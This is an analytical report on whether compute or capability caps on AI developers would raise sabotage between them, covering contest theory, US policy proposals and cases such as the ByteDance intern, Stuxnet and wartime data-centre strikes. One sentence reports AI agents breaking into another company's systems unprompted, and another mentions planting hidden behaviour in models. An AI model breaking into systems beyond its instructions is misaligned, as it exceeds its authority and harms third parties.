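# Would capping or equalising AI developers increase sabotage between them?

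## What counts as sabotage between AI developers, and what does equalising them mean?

Companies and governments that build advanced AI models compete to have the most capable one. Proposals to restrain that competition, mainly for safety, often limit how much computing power a developer may use or how capable its models may become. Such a limit can bring the leader closer to its rivals. In *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action*, Brown and Chowdhury (2016) use a mathematical model and evidence from British horse racing to argue that contestants sabotage each other more when a rule makes them more evenly matched.

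In the simplest case, two developers are racing and a rule slows the one in front. Each can spend its next ten million dollars on improving its own model or on damaging the other's. The question is whether the rule makes damage the better use of that money.

### Two ways to win

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, both want a government contract for AI services. Alder has 100,000 chips and Birch has 60,000. For simplicity, every thousand chips adds one point to the score of a company's best model, so Alder's model scores 100 and Birch's scores 60. The winner will make $1,000 million in profit, and the loser will pick up smaller customers worth $400 million.

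Economists call this a contest. *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey by Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), uses the term for any situation in which rivals spend resources to win a prize and cannot get them back, whoever wins. Patent races, elections and wars are examples. Alder and Birch are also in a contest, because the electricity Birch uses in a training run (the long computation in which a model learns from data) is gone even if Alder gets the contract. Money Birch spends on improving its own model is productive effort, while money it deliberately spends on making Alder perform worse is sabotage, or destructive effort. Only one of the two can win, and their chances add up to 100 per cent, so anything that lowers Alder's chance raises Birch's.

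The prize, v, is what the winner gains over the loser, here $600 million. It can shrink even if the contract's value stays the same. If the loser's smaller customers were worth $900 million, v would be only $100 million, and neither company would have much reason to compete, fairly or through sabotage. Models of rival states use the same quantity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. It includes a variable for the size of the winner's advantage and allows for the possibility that winning does the winner more harm than good.

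The gap, Δ, is the difference in strength between the rivals before either has made its choices, which is 40 points in the example. If Birch then ruins one of Alder's training runs and draws level, Δ is still 40, because the sabotage came afterwards. The gap can be measured in time as well as points. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how long restraint between a leading and a following country can last, also tracks how long the follower would need to catch up if the leader halted. Two followers with the same score can need different amounts of time, since one may do most of its own research and the other may depend on ideas that spread from the leader.

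The rivals also don't always know the size of the gap, because developers hold models internally before releasing them. In the account of competing AI firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a lag. Birch may therefore believe it trails by 40 points when it trails by 60.

Suppose Birch can spend $10 million either on extra training, which would raise its chance of winning by two percentage points, or on disrupting Alder, which would raise it by three. Two per cent of v is $12 million and three per cent is $18 million, so the expected net gain is $2 million from training and $8 million from sabotage, before counting sabotage's other costs. Chowdhury and Gürtler include punishment for detected sabotage and the expense of hiding it, and they treat retaliation as a further, indirect cost. If Birch sees a 10 per cent chance of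 a $100 million penalty, that adds an expected $10 million to the cost of sabotage and turns its $8 million gain into a $2 million loss.

The figures are made up, but the dispute is about how they would change if a rule brought Alder down towards Birch. The two questions are whether raising the chance of winning by a percentage point would then take fewer resources, and whether damaging the rival would take fewer resources than training to achieve the same gain.

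### Theft, hiring and ordinary competition

Plenty of hostile behaviour falls outside the definition. Chowdhury and Gürtler exclude punishment, where someone typically hurts a rule-breaker out of fairness, and nastiness, where someone does harm for its own sake. A saboteur, by contrast, expects a material gain. Cheating only partly overlaps with sabotage. A runner who takes a banned drug cheats by improving his own performance, while a boxer who puts a banned irritant on his gloves is both cheating and sabotaging his opponent. Some ways of damaging a rival are legal, so legality doesn't determine whether an act is sabotage.

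A rough test for most AI cases is whether the act would still benefit the developer if it did no harm to the rival. If it would, the act is not sabotage. Suppose Birch hires Alder's best engineer, trains its model on answers collected from Alder's model (a practice known as distillation), or outbids Alder for a shipment of chips. Alder may suffer in each case, and distillation may break its terms of service, but Birch would want the engineer, the answers and the chips even if Alder suffered nothing. By the same test, it would be sabotage for Birch to hire the engineer and give her nothing to do, or to buy chips to keep in a warehouse.

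Espionage falls into the same category as hiring. Suppose Birch steals Alder's model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that make it work. Birch's score rises from 60 to 100, matching Alder's, and Alder still has its model. If Birch instead degrades Alder's model until it scores 60, both companies end up at 60. The contest is equally close either way, but theft gives Birch a model it can use or sell whoever wins the contract, while sabotage only weakens its opponent. If the government refused to buy any model that scored below 80, the stolen weights could still win Birch the contract but the sabotage could not, because sabotage helps a company only where the outcome depends on its position relative to a rival.

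Some sources count theft as sabotage. The survey itself includes the Watergate burglary, a theft of information, among its examples. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) ranks hostile acts between states, from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to physical strikes, and it classes the theft of model weights as covert sabotage. That grouping makes sense for a government deciding how strongly to respond. It is less useful for studying how a rule changes incentives, because a thief and a saboteur want different things. The two acts are still connected in practice, and espionage comes first in the ranking because an attacker has to learn what there is to hit.

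Export controls are harder to classify. Chowdhury and Gurtler (2012), in *Sabotage in Contests*, the working-paper version of the survey, counted raising a rival's costs and denying it access to resources as sabotage. A government that forbids the sale of chips to a rival country does both. It acts deliberately, its own chipmakers lose sales, and the rival's models are weaker as a result. Export controls therefore fit the literal definition of sabotage, but so does much trade policy. It seems more useful to keep the word for damage to work, equipment, people or standing that the rival already has, though someone subject to the controls could reasonably object to leaving them out.

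### What an attacker can damage

AI developers are vulnerable to sabotage at several points, including their training data and training runs. Interference with either can leave a developer with a worse model after months of expense. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden tampering with models, does not cover attacks that merely slow a developer's training infrastructure, but it describes them as quite plausible in an intense race between the United States and China. Its main subject, planting hidden behaviour in a model, only partly overlaps with sabotage, because an attacker who wants a rival's model to serve him secretly may prefer that it work well.

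*Superintelligence Strategy* treats chip factories as possible targets for sabotage, along with the electricity and cooling that large data centres need. Staff can also be threatened or extorted, and an insider under pressure may do the damage himself.

A developer can damage a rival's reputation without a break-in. In their survey, Chowdhury and Gürtler describe advertisements in which the soup maker Progresso pointed out that 95 of Campbell's soups contained the flavour enhancer MSG; Campbell's US soup sales fell by 4 to 5 per cent. An AI developer could publicise a rival's safety failures in the same way. If the claims are true, the public may well be better off, and the survey accepts that this kind of sabotage can do good by exposing a competitor's falsehoods.

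Unlike damage to reputation, damage to a training run may not be visible, so two more terms are needed. Detection means establishing that an attack, rather than an accident, caused a failure. Attribution means establishing who carried out the attack, with some stated confidence. Brown and Chowdhury draw on an example of detection from horse racing, where stewards' enquiries separate accidental bumps between horses from intentional ones. Detection is harder for a developer whose model disappoints because, as *Superintelligence Strategy* points out, the results of training runs are difficult to predict even when nothing has gone wrong. An attack can therefore be mistaken for an ordinary disappointing result.

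Birch's 10 per cent risk of a penalty is the chance that Alder recognises an attack multiplied by the chance that it can then prove Birch's guilt. Alder might, for example, recognise half of all attacks and prove Birch's guilt in one in five of those. Better forensic work on either step would increase the expected penalty for sabotage, as would a larger penalty.

### Handicaps, head starts and caps

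A handicap weakens the stronger rival to narrow the gap, while a head start strengthens the weaker one. Taking 20,000 chips from Alder would be a handicap, and giving Birch 20,000 more would be a head start. *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2023) traces the word "handicap" to hand in cap, a 17th-century British game in which an umpire set the odds for an unequal bet. By the mid-18th century, the word was used in horse racing, where the umpire decided how much weight each horse should carry.

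The handicap and the head start each cut Δ from 40 to 20, and Chowdhury and colleagues note that contest models generally do not distinguish between them. The difference matters a lot for AI, because the handicap leaves the world's best AI model at 80 and the head start leaves it at 100. Anyone who wants limits because powerful AI models are dangerous will therefore care which one a government picks.

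A cap is a ceiling that applies to every rival, on an input such as compute (the processing power that trains and runs models) or on a result such as a model's measured capability. Brown and Chowdhury treat spending limits in political campaigns as a handicap on the candidate with the richest connections. But a common ceiling has that effect only if it takes more from the leader than from the follower. Here is what different ceilings on chips would do to Alder and Birch:

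| Ceiling on chips | Alder's score | Birch's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 120,000 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 80,000 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The table depends on both companies getting the same value from a chip. Suppose instead that Birch has poorer methods and gets only half a point per thousand chips, but has 120,000 of them. It still scores 60. A cap of 100,000 chips now doesn't affect Alder but lowers Birch's score to 50, which widens the gap from 40 points to 50. The leader in capability may not be the leader in compute, so a limit that constrains one may not constrain the other.

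A ceiling on capability avoids this problem but creates another. If no model may score above 80, Alder drops to 80 and Birch can eventually reach the same score. After that, neither can take the lead by building a more capable model, only by lowering the other's score, though they can still compete on price or reliability.

A cap does not always reduce the total effort that rivals make. Chowdhury and colleagues review two standard cases. In a lottery contest, where each rival's chance of winning equals its share of all the effort, a cap on effort never raises the total, because it holds back the stronger rivals. In an all-pay auction, where the rival that makes the most effort is certain to win, a cap that isn't too tight can raise the total if the rivals are unequal enough. This is probably because a weak rival has little reason to try against a much stronger one, and the cap gives it a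 chance. Neither result covers how rivals would divide their effort between improving their own work and damaging each other's.

### Companies and states

Suppose Alder can prove that Birch wrecked its training run. If both are companies under one legal system, Alder can sue, prosecutors can bring charges, and the government can take the contract away. In contest theory's terms, the companies have an organiser, an authority above them that sets the rules and can punish breaches. It can also impose a cap without their agreement.

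States have no authority above them with that power, so only retaliation remains to deter an attacker. Chowdhury and Gürtler give war as their example of a contest without a designer. In laboratory experiments they review, the threat of retaliation discouraged sabotage, provided that the players met more than once and the victim could learn who did it. They also report that if the target of retaliation can strike back, the exchange may escalate into the worst outcome for everyone.

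Some writers would base restraint on the threat of sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a version called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that bids for AI dominance should expect others to disable its project. The attacker would call this enforcement, but would also gain from the damage. Chowdhury and Gürtler warn that punishment and sabotage become indistinguishable when a powerful party can bend the norm in its own favour. In this report, such an attack counts as sabotage, whatever the motive.

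The arrangement also requires an odd level of security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which examines a similar standoff, says that projects would have to be secure enough to keep their technology from non-state groups but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. Two companies under the same courts don't need to stay vulnerable to each other.

In many plausible attacks, a state's hackers would target a foreign company. Prosecutors in the company's home country may charge the hackers by name, but they can seldom arrest them. Any response that hurts the attacker then has to come from the company's own government, which must decide whether to risk a dispute with another state over one firm's ruined training run.

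## Which proposed rules would cap or equalise AI developers?

In December 2026, several proposals to limit frontier developers (the companies and state projects whose models are the most capable or nearly so) were circulating in the United States, but none was law. Their backers want to give safety work time to catch up, and they say much less about how the limits would affect the capability gaps between developers.

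### Proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI developer Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down. Under his proposal, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, he suggested that companies might limit training compute, among other things.

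By 30 November, Amodei favoured a different sort of limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements. Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators would have little direct effect on the gap between developers. The other two, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors and a rule on the pace of the whole frontier, could change it a good deal.

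Amodei would rather control the overall pace of AI development with capability thresholds than with caps on compute, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI. A regulator would stop a company from training or deploying a model above a threshold unless safety had improved to match. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds, which a qualified agency would choose. The law would cover only frontier companies.

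The leader would reach each threshold first, and its rivals could gain on it while it waited for approval. But the rivals would then have to pass the same test. A leader with good safety work might pass in one month where a follower needs six, so the thresholds would probably narrow the gap at first and could widen it later.

The speed limit would make a company with a much more capable new model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next ones, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Its effect on the gap between companies depends on which model the new one is compared with. Suppose Alder, the leading company in the earlier example, finishes a powerful model on day 0 and Birch finishes an equally good one on day 60. If each model is compared with the same company's previous one, a 90-day wait holds Alder until day 90 and Birch until day 150, so Alder keeps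 its 60-day lead. If each is compared with the best model in the industry, only Alder has to wait, and Birch can start using its model on day 60, 30 days before Alder.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. Diario TI reports that it applies to models that advance the frontier, so it would slow Anthropic only when it leads. Some critics doubt that even the longer period would slow anyone much. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast". A wait that doesn't slow the leader won't help its rivals catch up.

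Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future* hours after Amodei's second essay. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The test at the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

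OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to measure capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the words that come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A score of 8 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower scores, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity. The comparison is only fair if every developer tests on the same text and no model was trained on it.

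OpenAI has started to publish its scores. If its rivals did the same, each would have a better idea of how big the gap is.

Like Amodei's thresholds, OpenAI's limits would bring developers closer together because the leader would have to stop first. It's unclear how much closer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

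OpenAI's earlier *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of a simpler limit, which would cap the growth of frontier capability at a certain rate per year. This would bind the leading developer, while developers behind it could grow faster until they caught up.

### Proposals for bans and treaties

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could face up to 20 years in prison.

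Their summary limits what a system can do and gives no figure for compute. It covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* covers an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". A model that only matched human performance would therefore be forbidden under the summary but allowed under the article's definition, unless it could disempower humanity, which both versions forbid.

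During the pause, the gap between American developers would stay roughly the same. Once work resumed, the ban would cap how far the leader could advance, and followers could catch up just below that cap. Developers abroad could catch up throughout, though the bill is meant to restrain them through international agreements and export controls. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill in September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

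In an earlier bill, announced in March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez instead proposed a moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centres (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*). That would protect whoever already has the most chips. Alder would keep its 100,000 chips, and Birch could not build the data centre it needs to match them.

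Other proposals start with an international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example treaty that would delay superintelligence until developers could build it safely. It also describes ways to locate existing AI chips and monitor them. Once inspectors know where the chips are, a treaty can set a fixed cap on the compute anyone may use for a training run. If the cap is low enough to constrain the leading country, other countries can catch up to it.

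A complete stop would instead preserve the gap, if everyone obeyed. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, argues for a stop and thinks it might have to last for decades. In that time, a follower could still copy or rediscover much of what the leader knew.

### Five rules and one pair of companies

Most of the proposals combine several mechanisms, so it helps to examine them one at a time. The table counts chips in units of ten thousand, so Alder's 100,000 chips appear as 10 and Birch's 60,000 as 6. All the limits are invented.

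| Rule | Example | Alder | Birch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10 | 6 | 1.67 |
| Fixed ceiling | Nobody may use more than 8 | 8 | 6 | 1.33 |
| Equal percentage cut | Each gives up half | 5 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Waiting period | 90 days before a new model may help build the next | 10 | 6 | 1.67 |
| Sliding scale | The leader may use 6, the follower up to 8 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Help for the laggard | Birch receives 2 more | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |

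The equal percentage cut is hard to classify because it leaves the ratio of compute unchanged but halves the difference, from 4 units to 2. If every thousand chips adds one point to a model's score, as in the earlier example, the cut narrows the gap from 40 points to 20. But extra compute usually brings diminishing returns, so it is probably more accurate to assume that each doubling adds ten points. Alder's lead would then be 10 × log₂(10/6), or about 7.4 points, both before and after the cut, while the fixed ceiling would reduce it to about 4.2. An equal cut therefore probably preserves most of the gap.

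The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests a percentage rule in *How to pace the US frontier*. Under this rule, companies might have to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable, or 0.5 units for Alder and 0.3 for Birch.

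These are minimum shares, however, and the companies may not start with the same split. Suppose Alder now spends 8 of its 10 units on making its models more capable, while Birch, which has more customers to serve, spends only 3 of its 6. The ratio between these two amounts, which is the one that matters for the race, is 2.67, and the rule lowers it to 1.67. Either company could also buy more chips and keep 5 per cent of those, which a fixed ceiling would not allow.

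The same group offers a waiting rule as an alternative. Companies could use AI in their research only if the model had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. In the group's modelling, progress is faster than under the percentage rule at lower levels of capability and slower at higher ones. Every company would have to use old models, so an American company would keep its lead in time over another. A Chinese developer outside the rule might do better, because the group expects companies to release models to the public before using them in their own research, and the developer could use those models immediately.

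Formula One motor racing uses a sliding scale that gives teams less wind-tunnel and aerodynamic simulation time the higher they stand in the championship. None of the AI proposals above uses a sliding scale, which would equalise rivals more aggressively than any of them. A fixed ceiling can only bring Alder down to Birch's level, whereas a sliding scale can put Birch ahead. On the scale in the table, Birch could buy two more units of chips and have 8 to Alder's 6, at least until the regulator decided Birch was the leader and swapped their allowances.

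Help for the laggard is the only entry in the table that adds compute, and few people who worry about powerful AI want more compute at the frontier. The AI Futures Project's publication requirement would help laggards a little. Companies would have to publish their safety research results and most of the code, so every competitor would get any capability advance that came out of that research. The group wants this to discourage companies from doing capability research under the name of safety, so if the rule worked, laggards wouldn't receive much.

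Under the group's favourite option, which doesn't fit in the table, independent assessors would estimate the risk of catastrophe from each company's work, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1 per cent a month. A company of any size could move faster if it had a safer way of working, so the gap would grow if that company was Alder.

### Why equal compute need not mean equal capability

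Suppose a ceiling limits Alder and Birch to 6 units of compute each, but Alder's training methods are twice as efficient. Alder can then do as much with its 6 units as Birch could with 12. Because compute and efficiency multiply, a rule that equalises only compute leaves the leader's other advantages intact.

Those advantages can be large. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson guessed in 2023 that about half of AI progress over the previous five years had come from sources other than compute, such as better algorithms, data and tools.

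Past models have probably become more important since then, because developers use them to build new ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A new ceiling on training compute would let Anthropic keep its existing models. Of the five rules, only the waiting period directly limits what a developer can do with its best model, and that limit is temporary.

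A developer can also be more capable than one would expect from its chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an analysis, cited by Anthropic, that puts the computing capacity of chips from Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese developers have still stayed close to the frontier, which Anthropic attributes partly to smuggled chips and the use of American compute through data centres in other countries. The figures compare two chipmakers, so they understate how much compute Chinese developers can use.

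A compute cap therefore doesn't reliably equalise developers. It removes Alder's lead if that lead comes from having more chips, but if the lead comes from better methods, the gap will hardly change even when both companies comply fully.

### How big is the gap now?

Amodei estimates that American AI companies are usually within a few months of each other and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, WPXI reports. He gave these estimates to explain why Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks was substantial. The estimates warrant some caution, because smaller gaps make Anthropic's sacrifice look bigger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts America's lead over China higher than Amodei does and, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, particularly doubts that China would go on to push the frontier far by itself.

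Still, if Amodei is roughly right, American companies are already close together, so a rule that equalised them would mainly prevent a gap from opening. The same rule could let Chinese developers close a larger gap, of six months or a year, while the Americans waited.

The two leading American developers are already closely matched, and a cap would keep them that way for longer. If Brown and Chowdhury are right that closely matched rivals sabotage each other more, a cap could therefore increase sabotage between the two.

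### Export controls push the other way

Amodei wants to slow American companies without giving up their lead over Chinese ones. Diario TI reports that he would pair the new law with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, argues that there is an unresolved tension between asking America to slow down and asking it to widen its lead.

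The two aims can at least be compatible arithmetically. Suppose Birch is a Chinese company. An American ceiling of 8 would cut Alder from 10 units of compute to 8 and leave Birch at 6. If export controls also cut Birch to 4, Alder would again lead by 4 units, as it did before either rule, but would have twice as much compute as Birch instead of 1.67 times as much. Together, the two rules would slow the race as a whole but make it less equal.

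The AI Futures Project thinks that an American slowdown would slow China even without tighter controls. Chinese companies learn from American models through distillation, and they can steal algorithms and models. With less to copy at the frontier, they would progress more slowly too, so America's lead would shrink by less than the length of its delay. This seems plausible for a follower that depends on copying, but less so for one that does most of its own research.

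Tighter US rules on remote access to chips led Nvidia to suspend shipments to South-East Asia, Diario TI reports. Developers in China could therefore fall further behind in compute before any American cap takes effect.

### Can companies agree limits among themselves?

Leading companies could in theory agree to slow down together without an act of Congress. But they would risk breaking the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output.

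Courts treat some agreements, including price fixing and bare restrictions on output, as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects on the market. They judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The choice of test would probably decide the case. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification would be unlikely to save a pact whose sole purpose was to restrict production. Companies that funded safety research together but set their own development timetables would be in a much better position. An existing law on joint research and production offers only partial protection.

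Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that he asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits. OpenAI's November proposal relies on shared standards and, as Diario TI notes, gives government no specific role, so it would face the same antitrust problem if the companies tried to turn it into a binding pact. A statute that imposed limits directly would largely avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its competitors.

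Some opponents object to the effect of such rules, whatever their legal form. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that regulation would burden newcomers with costs that only established companies can afford. Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers the objection, but a newcomer would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor. The leading companies could then end up closer together and further ahead of everyone else.

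Without a waiver or a new law, a company can still handicap itself by slowing down alone. If a company with a three-month lead delayed its next model by six weeks while its rivals carried on, it would give up nearly half that lead.

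## What sabotage of AI work and of comparable programmes is on record?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of one frontier developer deliberately sabotaging another. The nearest cases involve a different kind of attacker or victim. A Chinese company accused its own intern of tampering with model training, armies have hit data centres in wartime, and AI agents have broken into another company's systems without being told to. The best-studied sabotage of a rival's strategic programme is the Stuxnet worm, which damaged a uranium plant.

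None of these cases followed a rule that brought rivals closer together, so they can't show whether such a rule increases sabotage. They are more useful for estimating how far an attack sets the victim back and how long the victim takes to recognise it.

### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed a doctoral intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a model-training project, according to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages*. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company alleges he tampered with the project in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. If the allegation is true, ByteDance found the tampering and identified the culprit within two or three months.

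The public heard about the sabotage only in October, from Chinese social media. Fortune (2024) describes posts that put the damage at up to $10 million. Other posts alleged that the intern attended meetings about the problem while pretending to know nothing. ByteDance dismissed rumours that it had lost millions of dollars and thousands of graphics chips, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*. It admitted interference with a research project in its commercialisation technology team, but said its official projects and other business were unaffected.

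In November ByteDance sued the intern in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that it is unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, and for such a large sum. The court accepted the case, but no ruling appears to have been reported, so the claims remain allegations. The company's account of the damage also needs some caution, because it had reason to understate the harm to its customers and to exaggerate it in court.

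The accused was a capable researcher. Shenzhen Daily's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award* (2024) reports that a paper he had co-written at ByteDance won an award in December 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. The knowledge needed to run training successfully also enables someone to make it fail without an obvious cause.

If ByteDance is right, the intern was competing with his colleagues for resources, and his motive had nothing to do with a rival company. A cap on compute could intensify that kind of competition, since a company's researchers would have fewer chips to share. But one untested allegation is very weak evidence for this.

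### Stuxnet

Iran's Natanz plant enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope used in reactors and bombs. Stuxnet, a computer worm that copied itself from machine to machine on USB sticks, covertly changed the output of the devices that set the speed of the centrifuges' motors, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* describes an earlier, more complex version that attacked the rotors through excess pressure instead.

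Van Dine writes in a chapter for the Project on Nuclear Issues that centrifuges at Natanz began to break at unusually high rates in late 2009. The machines were fragile and antiquated, so a mechanical fault was a plausible explanation. Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in June 2010, so its later version had been breaking machines for at least half a year before outsiders knew of it. Langner dates the attackers' change of tactics to between 2008 and 2009, which means the whole campaign may have gone unnoticed for about two years.

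When the Stuxnet worm was found, its effects were still unclear. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted in late 2010 that a software attack had affected centrifuges, but Iran did not confirm that Stuxnet was responsible. Press reports in 2012 attributed the operation to the United States and Israel, but neither government has formally claimed responsibility.

The attack destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges, nearly a fifth of those in operation. Estimates of the resulting delay vary a great deal:

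| Source of the estimate | Effect on Iran's programme |
|---|---|
| US government | Delayed progress towards a weapons capability by 1.5 to 2 years |
| Institute for Science and International Security | Slowed the plant's expansion in 2010, but not the growth of its uranium stockpile |
| Jon Lindsay, University of Toronto | At best, a temporary fall in the rate of enrichment |
| Barzashka | Possibly a net benefit to Iran |

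The institute's conclusion comes from a later report, which the Iran Times quotes. According to that report, the Iranians probably didn't know why the machines were breaking, and they shut down many cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) for months. That precaution probably limited the damage, but it also took working machines out of use, so some of the delay came from Iran's own response.

Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, is the most sceptical about Stuxnet's impact. She calls the evidence for it circumstantial and inconclusive, and argues that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed.

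The Cato Institute points out that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013, and suggests that the Stuxnet attacks spurred Iran to produce more. The figures are consistent with that but don't establish it, because the stockpile might have grown even faster without Stuxnet.

The estimates also measure different things. A plant can lose a fifth of its centrifuges and maintain its output by running the others better, and output is only one factor in when a country could build a bomb. The lower estimates seem better supported because they rest mostly on what happened at the plant. The American estimate also depends on a guess about when Iran would otherwise have had a weapons capability, and the government was judging its own operation.

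An AI developer might recover from similar sabotage more easily than Iran did. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to one saved before the tampering began, whereas Iran had to replace its broken rotors. But the developer has to know that tampering occurred and roughly when it began. Otherwise it may repeat the damaged run, or abandon a good method because the results looked bad.

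### Physical attacks on data centres

Armed forces struck data centres in at least three countries in the first ten months of 2026, always during a war. Oladimeji (2026) reports in *Ukrainian Forces Hit Data Center in Russian-occupied Prymorsk* that Ukraine's drone forces hit a data centre in Prymorsk, a Ukrainian city under Russian occupation, in February. The unit involved said its targets that day supported Russia's energy supply, aviation or communications in the area.

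On 1 March Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* calls this the first time a country has deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. The Prymorsk strike came earlier, but that site may not have been commercial.

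Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres were at least partly connected to AI. The US military used AWS for some of its work, including running Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence functions, according to Fortune's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had chosen the Bahrain site deliberately, to find out what role such centres played in supporting the enemy's military. Georgia Tech is less sure that Iran meant to hit it. In any case, Iran was trying to hurt an enemy in a war and had no frontier model of its own that the attacks could help catch up with the leaders.

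The strikes also cut off banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region. In September AWS concluded that it could not restore data held only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or by copying data they could still reach.

TechRadar's *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (2026) reports that Russia began striking Ukrainian data centres in late September, saying that Ukrainian military intelligence used them. One strike in Kyiv killed four people. Ukraine then attacked data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company that trains its own language models. It first struck Sasovo, where Yandex kept two of its three supercomputers, on 8 October. According to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have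 lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*, by 11 October Ukrainian drones had also hit a site in the Kaluga region and another in Vladimir, where Yandex kept the third. Ukraine next targeted a Sberbank data centre that was still under construction.

In October, Ukraine hit sites that held about 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity, and full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex permanently lost almost 3 per cent of the affected customer data.

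The strikes' effect on Yandex's AI work is much less clear. On 15 October, Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reported that fire and smoke had probably done serious damage to all three supercomputers. Cleaning them could take months, and replacing their Nvidia chips could take years because of shortages. Eleven days later, Yandex said that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

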